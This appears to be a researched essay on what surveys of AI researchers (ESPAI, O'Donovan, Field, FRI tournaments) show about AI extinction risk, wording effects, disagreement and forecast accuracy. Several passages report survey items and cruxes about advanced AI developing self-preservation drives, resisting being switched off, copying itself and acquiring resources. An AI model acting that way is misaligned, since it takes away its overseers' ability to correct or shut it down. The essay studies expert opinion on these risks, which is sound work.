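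The mean for the 100-year version was slightly lower than for the version without a time limit, as it should be. Taken literally, the two means imply that respondents place almost nine tenths of the danger in the next century, but they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The answers about "extremely bad" outcomes are harder to explain. This question covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents answer it assuming that HLMI will exist, so it should produce higher numbers than the others. Its mean was 9.0%, compared with about 16.6% for the other three versions combined. The groups can't have differed much in their opinions, because almost everyone answered both kinds of question. A likely reason for the gap is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to disaster meant giving less to something else. In the other questions, they could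 write 20% without considering what that left for good outcomes.

Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is true of the medians but not of the means. They also suggest that most of the probability people give to "extremely bad" outcomes may be for extinction or severe disempowerment, since questions about each get similar answers. That inference is weak because "extremely bad" outcomes are the broader category but have the lower mean.

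The wording of the question affects whether researchers seem to be getting more worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, although only 149 people answered it in 2022.

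### What "extinction" leaves out

Suppose two researchers both answer 10% to the general question. One sees a 9% chance that everybody dies and a 1% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The other reverses those figures. A headline about a "10% chance of extinction" would be roughly right for the first researcher but ten times too high for the second.

AI Impacts included disempowerment because it wanted to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. It has some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the answers. Several respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction. But these comments can't be turned into a percentage.

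The distinction between extinction and disempowerment matters to someone deciding what to prevent, though for some purposes it is unimportant because both outcomes would be terrible and permanent. AI Impacts points out that the two words may bring different causes to mind. "Extinction" might suggest an engineered plague, while "disempowerment" might suggest governments and companies gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back. Laboratory security would help prevent the plague but do little to stop the handover of decisions. A survey could avoid the problem by asking for separate numbers for extinction and disempowerment.

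### One in a million, or five in a hundred

The largest effect of wording comes from an experiment on the public. In 2023 Karger and others asked college graduates in different ways to estimate existential risks from AI. Some participants first saw the odds of various rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

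The experiment changed two things at once, so its result does not show how much each change contributed. The examples gave people very small numbers to compare AI with, and the "1 in X" format made small numbers easier to write. A percentage box makes them harder to give, since most people will enter a whole number and the smallest one above zero is 1%.

If AI researchers are just as easily influenced, ESPAI's 5% could mean very little. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a tiny probability. If the effect were common and lasting, people who had thought hard about AI risk, and had come across other rare dangers while doing so, should give much lower estimates than everyone else. But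 those who report having thought about it a lot give similar or somewhat higher estimates. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one result showing this effect, and that even if the result is replicated, the lower answers may not be more reliable.

These are good arguments against the idea that researchers have tiny probabilities in mind but write them down badly. AI Impacts accepts that this may happen at the bottom of the scale, where some answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as small fractions of a percent. That could apply to many people, since the answer at the 25th percentile in the 2024 round was 1%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* But the median wouldn't change, and the mean would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point if everyone in the lowest quarter had written 1% and meant zero.

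The reply is less convincing if respondents have no number in mind until they are asked for one. A researcher who thinks only that catastrophe is "unlikely but possible" might sincerely write 5% in a percentage box and 1 in 10,000 after reading about lightning. Neither answer would be a mistake. The comparison with people who have thought a lot about the risk doesn't rule this out, since those people may have started or kept thinking about it because they were worried.

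Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might occur among their respondents "at some scale", though they think expertise and mathematical training might reduce it. They do not report testing this on AI researchers. A test could be added to ESPAI by randomly assigning respondents to one of the question formats, with or without examples. It would also help to include examples of more likely events, because lightning is no more neutral a comparison than a coin toss.

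### Half give it 10%, but 3% name it first

Two large surveys of AI researchers from 2024 seem to contradict each other. In ESPAI's December round, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey that summer, only about 3% named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from people who had written AI-related preprints, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Of these 4,260, 3,718 replied to the open question. The researchers sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning each reply to up to three.

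Malicious use was the most common worry, but only 10.6% of respondents named it. Misuse followed with 9.9%, then misinformation with 8.8% and jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk had 3.4%, or about 126 people, close to inequality at 3.8% and privacy at 4.0%. When people can name only one worry and their replies fall into dozens of categories, most categories will be small, so the 4.0% for privacy doesn't show that researchers don't care about it.

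The choice of categories also affects how many replies count as existential risk. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) are separate categories, but some of these replies probably describe dangers that ESPAI's question includes. Adding all three to existential risk gives 10.4%, or less if some replies were counted in more than one category. The combined group would be near the top of the list, though merging malicious use with misuse would create a larger one. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the survey's main coder acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

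Even without any regrouping, both results can be true of the same people. If 51 of 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and three of the 100 call it their greatest worry, then at least 48 of the 51 are more worried about something else. Similarly, ESPAI's respondents were more likely to express serious concern about false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

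"Worry" can also mean different things. Grace and colleagues note that their survey can't show whether people who call a scenario concerning think it especially likely, especially disastrous or both. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three AI risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but only 20th for severity. Part of the difference may arise because experts rated severity only for risks in their own areas but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

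Another result from O'Donovan and colleagues shows how much a prompt can matter. When respondents chose from a list of possible harms, the use of data without consent was among the three most popular choices. In the open question, only 4.0% raised privacy and 1.1% the way developers obtain training data. Many researchers evidently object to the practice when they see it on a list, but it isn't the first thing they think of. The same could be true of extinction, since an open question shows what is already on people's minds, not what they would think about a subject if a closed question raised it.

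O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much more as a "normal" technology than public debate suggests. They want policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their data support their account of what researchers worry about most. Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes further than the data, because the survey didn't require anyone to say whether existential risk concerned them at all. The policy advice doesn't follow from the 3% alone either, since a government might reasonably prepare for a disaster that few people call their main worry.

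They also criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and argue that asking for probabilities reveals very little about uncertainty or diversity of opinion. Someone who has barely considered the subject can indeed give a precise-looking percentage. But ESPAI's answers do show diversity. In 2024 a quarter were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher, a range the open question could not have revealed.

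AI Impacts draws a narrower conclusion from its numbers than the one in many headlines. It says they disprove the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that they justify a serious investigation of the danger, but that people should treat them as rough estimates. The 3% doesn't conflict with that, because more than a hundred researchers chose to write about existential risk when they could have written about anything.

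## How much of the spread in answers is real disagreement?

Some of the wide spread in ESPAI's answers on extinction or disempowerment comes from researchers who believe different things. But two researchers with the same vague opinion can write down different numbers, so the spread may overstate how divided the field is. ESPAI's combined forecasts of dates also mix differences between people with each person's own uncertainty.

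### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues calculate ESPAI's published dates by fitting a curve to the three points each respondent gives, such as a 50% chance by 2045, and then averaging the curves. The curves are gamma distributions, whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Tom Adamczewski examined the resulting errors in his reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, which Ben Weinstein-Raun announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (December 2024). One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000. The fitting method allows this because it counts a ten-point error as equally bad anywhere on the scale, although moving from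 90% to nearly 100% changes a forecast much more than moving from 50% to 60%.

Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of curve can therefore misrepresent individual researchers' views, but it has little effect on the headline dates.

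### Doubt within people and differences between them

Averaging the curves hides more than fitting them does. Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and another is certain of 2065. Their average forecast is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years. Two researchers who each forecast 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years would produce an average with the same centre and spread. The spread comes entirely from disagreement in the first case and entirely from each researcher's own uncertainty in the second.

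The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits into two parts:

total variance = average individual variance + variance between individuals

The last term is the variance of the researchers' central forecasts. To see why the rule holds, call the centre of one researcher's forecast m, its standard deviation s, and the centre of the average forecast M. The average squared distance between that researcher's possible dates and M is s² + (m − M)². Averaging this over all researchers gives the two terms.

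The sum is 0 + 225 for the researchers who are certain of 2035 and 2065, and 225 + 0 for those who agree on 2050. A third pair might choose 2038 and 2062, each give or take nine years, for a sum of 81 + 144, which is also 225. The average forecast has the same mean and standard deviation for all three pairs, so nobody could use those two figures to tell the pairs apart.

The rule doesn't work well on ESPAI's dates because some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. Among people who were asked for a number of years, the mean time until a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was therefore about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

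The law of total variance also applies to events that either happen or don't, such as an AI catastrophe. If people's probabilities average P, the total variance is P × (1 − P), and the part due to differences between individuals is the square of the standard deviation of their answers. In 2023, answers to the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The total variance is therefore 0.162 × 0.838, or 0.136, and differences between individuals account for 0.23², or 0.053, which is 39% of the total.

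That share would be zero if everyone had answered 16.2%, and 100% if 16.2% of respondents had been certain of catastrophe and the rest certain it would not happen. For the other two versions of the question, the share was 40% and 43%. By this measure, more of the uncertainty lies within individual researchers than between them. This is consistent with another result from the same round, in which 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run effects of HLMI.

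### Averages, medians and the range they conceal

Adamczewski takes the median of respondents' probabilities for each year rather than the mean. Suppose three researchers put the chance of FAOL by some year at 0%, 5% and 85%. The mean is 30% and the median is 5%. If they put the chance by a later year at 10%, 95% and 99%, the mean is 68% and the median is 95%. A median forecast therefore tends to start lower and finish higher than a mean forecast, which makes it look more confident.

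Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four specific occupations in the survey. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL hardly moved, because the two kinds of curve cross near the middle, but the later parts of the curves differed a great deal. The published average forecast for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. An average can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents still give almost no chance, so a minority who expect FAOL to take many centuries can keep the average below that level. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and says he picked it for mathematical convenience.

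Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. For two people, this means multiplying their odds together and taking the square root. If one researcher answers 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this method on ESPAI because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% pulls the result down to zero.

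He is much more confident that summaries should show how far individuals differ. The charts in the published papers have a shaded band around the average forecast, which readers could easily mistake for the range of opinion. The band shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, so it gets narrower as more people answer, even if they agree no more than before. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

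The table shows some of the answers from 2023, before any curve fitting. Seventy percent of respondents gave answers between the values in the low and high columns.

| Question | Low (15th percentile) | Median | High (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
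| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |

Adamczewski's own summary combines HLMI and FAOL and both answer formats. In it, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He concedes that part of this range comes from the wording, and that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. This objection applies less to the table, because everyone in a given row answered the same question in the same format. Some still thought HLMI within 20 years very unlikely, while others thought it probable.

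Opinion on FAOL seems polarised. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of forecasts near 0% and another near 100%, so few respondents gave a forecast close to the combined figure of about 50%. Some of the split may arise because he pooled answers given in two different formats. The forecasts for HLMI never split so sharply.

Respondents may not have realised how far apart they were. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much". Someone near the median could correctly answer "not much" however wide the range was. But about 30% of the probabilities given for HLMI within 20 years were below 4% or above 75%, so many people with unusual forecasts probably thought their views were fairly typical.

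### Different numbers without different beliefs

Rounding is the most visible distortion in individual answers, but it adds little to the spread. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5% moves their answer by at most 2.5 percentage points, which can't produce a standard deviation of 23. Near zero, rounding can even hide disagreement. Two researchers who put an event's probability at 0.01% and 2% may both write 0%, although the second thinks it is 200 times as likely.

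An answer of 50% is harder to interpret because it can mean either "as likely as not" or "I have no idea". Suppose 100 researchers all think a catastrophe is unlikely but are very unsure. Ninety write 5%, and ten write 50% to express their uncertainty. The standard deviation of their answers is 13.5 points, more than half the standard deviation ESPAI found, even though the researchers don't disagree. Nobody knows how many of ESPAI's respondents used 50% in this way.

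Some respondents also misread the questions. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, as if HLMI could be less likely to exist by 2043 than by 2033. Others wrote a calendar year instead of a number of years. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, computing progress or other inputs, they got so many answers of 0% and 100% that they suspected a misunderstanding. They could remove or correct clearly impossible answers, but misreadings that produced plausible numbers remain in the data.

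Respondents can also understand every word of a question and still imagine different AI systems. Severin Field asked AI experts about the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. One answered that people assume the warnings are "exclusively about LLMs", the large language models behind today's chatbots. A respondent who pictures a chatbot and one who pictures a system that outperforms every scientist could give very different probabilities even if they agree on how dangerous each system would be.

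Finally, someone who has never thought about a question has to make up an answer on the spot, and might give a different one next week. Asking the same people twice would show how much of the spread comes from this. If each answer is a stable opinion plus random variation, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the share of the variance that is stable. With a correlation of 0.6, 60% of the variance between people would reflect lasting differences, and ESPAI's standard deviation of 23 points would fall to about 18 without the random part.

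LEAP could run this test on its standing panel, but ESPAI can't easily do so because it surveys new people each time. ESPAI's existing data could still help a little. Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, so researchers could check whether the same people gave high answers to both. But the result might exaggerate how stable opinions are, because people who remember their earlier answer may try to be consistent.

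### Do researchers have a probability to report?

A more radical view is that most researchers have no probability of catastrophe in mind and come up with one only when surveyed. Portfolio points out that the figures are expert estimates of an unprecedented risk, not measured frequencies. A doctor can base an operation's 5% death rate on past operations, but an AI researcher has no past cases to count and no agreed model to consult, and probably never makes a decision that depends on whether the figure is 2% or 20%. If "5%" and "20%" both mean "I can't rule it out", the spread between them isn't disagreement. The almost million-fold effect of the "1 in X" format on the public's estimates is what one would expect if people had no number in mind beforehand.

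People can have a belief without having a precise number. A researcher who can't choose between 2% and 10% may still be sure that a catastrophe is less likely than a coin landing heads and more likely than winning the lottery. A range would describe this belief more accurately. If one person's range is 1–10% and another's is 5–20%, they may not disagree, even if one writes 3% and the other 15%. Someone whose range is 40–80% disagrees with both. If so, a survey that asks for a single number overstates disagreement between people with similar views but can still detect large differences. Asking respondents for the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable would help distinguish real disagreement from apparent disagreement.

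The answers about timing, at least, also show some sign of reflecting real beliefs. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2023, the researchers who had studied in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined. Arbitrary answers would be unlikely to vary so consistently with people's backgrounds.

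The results on catastrophe are also stable from one round to the next, but this is weaker evidence of real disagreement than it seems. The standard deviation for the general question was 22.1 points in 2022 and 23 in 2023, and the mean hardly changed. If people in both years made up their answers on the spot in much the same way, the distributions would be similar even if no individual would have given the same answer twice. It is more informative to check whether people who give different answers about the danger also hold different beliefs that would explain them.

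### A tool or an agent

Field's survey did this. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of the statements, with the percentage who agreed and the average rating in each professional group.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
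|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
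| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concludes that experts fall into two clusters. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge, want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously, and prefer to build AGI later. We would expect this pattern if the disagreement were real, because the beliefs in each cluster support one another. For example, someone who expects a machine to resist being switched off has a reason to worry.

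The clusters consist of statements and don't divide the respondents into two camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, a threshold at which one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must have agreed with statements from both clusters. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth agreed with both. The groups' average ratings were also closest on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, although that belief is central to seeing AI as an agent.

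Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. He asked about terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, like staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.) People who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

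Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with it. If so, part of the spread in surveys like ESPAI would disappear if everyone read the same papers. His data can't establish this, because he measured knowledge and concern at the same time. Unfamiliarity may keep people unconcerned, but people who aren't concerned also have little reason to read about the danger. Both may also depend on where someone works. Safety researchers know safety terms because of their jobs, and most of those in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

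The groups are also small. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people at most. Only about 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% of them who thought people can always turn AIs off were about four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation. Field nevertheless describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong in his conclusion. He also acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

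One part of the survey was an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as evidence that the two outlooks are robust. But the result may only mean that a five-minute reading is too short to change much, or that 87 people divided among four readings are too few to detect a modest effect.

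Like the sceptics, the most concerned respondents had gaps in their knowledge, as they knew slightly less about standard machine learning. Each side might learn something from reading what the other has read.

### When the two sides talk to each other

If most of the spread came from misreadings and improvised numbers, it should shrink when people have time to think, use the same definitions and hear one another's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months forecasting threats to humanity, with incentives to forecast carefully and to persuade one another.

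Grace and colleagues report median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters gave 0.38%, and the 15 experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%. Among another 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, the AI experts gave 3%, and the nuclear and biological experts gave 2%. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the ratio is uncertain because the number of experts was small. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%.

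Months of debate barely brought the superforecasters and experts closer together, and AI was the threat they disagreed about most. Careless answers can't easily explain that. But the participants had many other threats to discuss, so they may not have discussed AI deeply enough to find out why they disagreed.

The institute therefore ran a smaller study on AI alone, which Rosenberg, Karger and others published in 2024. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about how dangerous AI is. The concerned participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

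The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups made fairly similar predictions about the next few years and seemed to understand each other's arguments. They disagreed about what would happen later, and about how much evidence it should take to believe in something as extraordinary as human extinction.

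The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Both groups thought serious harm quite possible in the long run, so much of their dispute may be about how soon AI could do such harm and how severe it would be.

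The study shows that informed people can disagree about AI risk by a factor of more than 100 after long discussion. It can't show how common such disagreement is, because the organisers chose people who already disagreed. Most ESPAI respondents gave answers between 0.12% and 20%. Many of them have thought about the question far less than the study's participants, so improvised answers could account for much more of the spread among them.

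Other research also finds agreement about the near future and disagreement about what follows. The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI research, and would turn from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

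When the forecasters considered a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts started at 20%. The rise suggests that the superforecasters were sceptical partly because they doubted AI would be able to do such projects, and people can check whether it can. But the experts would presumably raise their estimate in that scenario too, so the two groups might still be far apart.

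## How accurate are researchers' forecasts?

A survey of AI researchers can show what they believe even if their forecasts are inaccurate. If 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, that describes their beliefs whether or not AI ever harms anyone. Someone checking Jacob Coxon's account of his colleagues could therefore use a survey full of bad forecasts. But a survey is evidence about the future only if researchers' forecasts tend to match events, which matters to a legislator who wants to know how long society has to prepare. Some of the forecasts are now old enough to check.

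### Thirty-two predictions from 2016

In the 2016 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code. Some respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the median answers against what developers had publicly shown by February 2023. He judged that ten of the tasks had become feasible, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts on his rough calculation.

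| Task | Even chance by | Levermore's verdict in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Reached |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not reached |
| Win at StarCraft | 2021 | Not reached |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2022 | Not reached |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Reached early |
| Generate video from a photograph | 2026 | Reached early |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 2026 | Reached early |

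Compared with the forecasts, Levermore thinks AI advanced faster in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Levermore summarised the results with a Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over all the tasks, where p is the probability forecast for a task and o is 1 if AI reached it and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two thirds as long. Levermore concludes that they were right about the general pace.

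The score is much weaker evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Someone who knew that AI would be able to do ten of the tasks, but not which ones, could have given each task a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. Levermore got a worse score, 0.31, when he shuffled the forecast dates among the tasks, but he shuffled them only once, and shuffling puts confident forecasts on the wrong tasks, which raises the Brier score sharply. His method also rounded most of the forecasts down to 10%. This did not worsen the researchers' score, though he suspects it did. Joining each task's three points with straight lines instead gives 0.22.

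### What one disputed verdict is worth

One task required an AI to explain its game play concisely. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum copy of the assessment, argued that this had been reached, citing Meta's system for playing the strategy game Diplomacy. The reader had also played chess against ChatGPT, which explained all its moves until it began making impossible ones. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, which rose to 0.21 after he changed two verdicts, counting the game-play task as reached and no longer counting StarCraft.

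The game-play task accounts for the whole change. Levermore treated the forecast for it as 10%, which adds (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01, to the total if AI has not achieved the task, and (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, if it has. The difference of 0.80, divided by 32 tasks, is 0.025. Changing the StarCraft verdict did not affect the score, because researchers had given that task a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast adds 0.25 either way.

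Other verdicts are just as open to dispute. Levermore judged that AI could not yet beat professionals at all Atari games, but AI Impacts had already counted that task as reached in *Atari early*, ahead of its 50% date of 2026. Accepting that verdict would raise the score to 0.24. Levermore also left out GPT-4 because OpenAI released it after his cut-off date, later in March 2023.

He was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 tasks had been reached. If the number was 15, and the extra five were all tasks whose forecasts he had rounded to 10%, the score would be 0.34, about as bad as guessing at random. If it was 7, and he had wrongly accepted three such tasks, the score would be 0.14. The same forecasts could therefore look good or little better than guessing, depending on who judges which tasks were reached.

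The wording of the questions also affects the forecasts. Respondents who were asked for years put a 50% chance of AI writing a top-forty hit ten years away, while others who were asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore scored only the first kind of answer, because the ten years did not end until 2026. A new assessment could include both kinds. It could also score many more tasks, since 28 of the 32 had a 50% date of 2026 or earlier, and only eight had reached theirs when Levermore did his scoring.

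### The later rounds

It is too soon to score the 2022 and 2023 surveys fairly. The combined forecasts in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of reaching each of these milestones by 2028: building a payment-processing site from scratch, writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model. Until 2028, results can show that AI reached a milestone early but not that it missed one, so a tally made today would make researchers look more cautious than they may turn out to have been.

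AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in the questionnaire, whether or not Grace and colleagues thought AI had achieved them. If Levermore's verdicts are right, respondents in October 2023 were still estimating dates for ten tasks that AI had achieved by February, so the correct answer for those tasks was zero years. Yet the 50% dates for the 32 tasks had moved only one year earlier on average since 2022, and 11 had moved later. This suggests that many researchers don't closely follow progress outside their speciality. A commenter on Levermore's assessment who had looked at the 2022 milestone data called it "total garbage", which is too harsh, since each respondent estimated only four tasks and those may have had nothing to do with their own work.

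### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer comparison between groups because its experts and superforecasters forecast the same events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions with known answers. Four concerned AI progress on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

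| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-level performance in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI progress surprised experts, and it surprised superforecasters even more. A single development, language models improving faster than expected, could explain all four results, so they are not independent tests of judgment. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse, with an average accuracy that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

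Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This is a reason to trust a survey's combined forecast more than a forecast from any one researcher, however famous.

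The Forecasting Research Institute has found similar underestimation on LEAP, its standing panel. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

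The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Models may do worse on later sets, but the forecast was about the best score, so it will still resolve at 33% or higher. A commenter adds that the third-quarter set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. Their forecast was too low, but with so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, so the result is poor evidence of how far they underestimated its ability.

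In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This passed the public's median forecast more than seven months before the end of the year and almost reached the other two.

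### From benchmarks to extinction

Researchers forecasting benchmark scores can extrapolate from earlier scores and usually learn within a few years whether they were right. They can do neither when forecasting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports LEAP experts' forecasts of an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and at 0.08%, 1% and 2% if it progresses slowly. Because these probabilities are low, years without such a disaster could reveal little about whether the forecasts were accurate.

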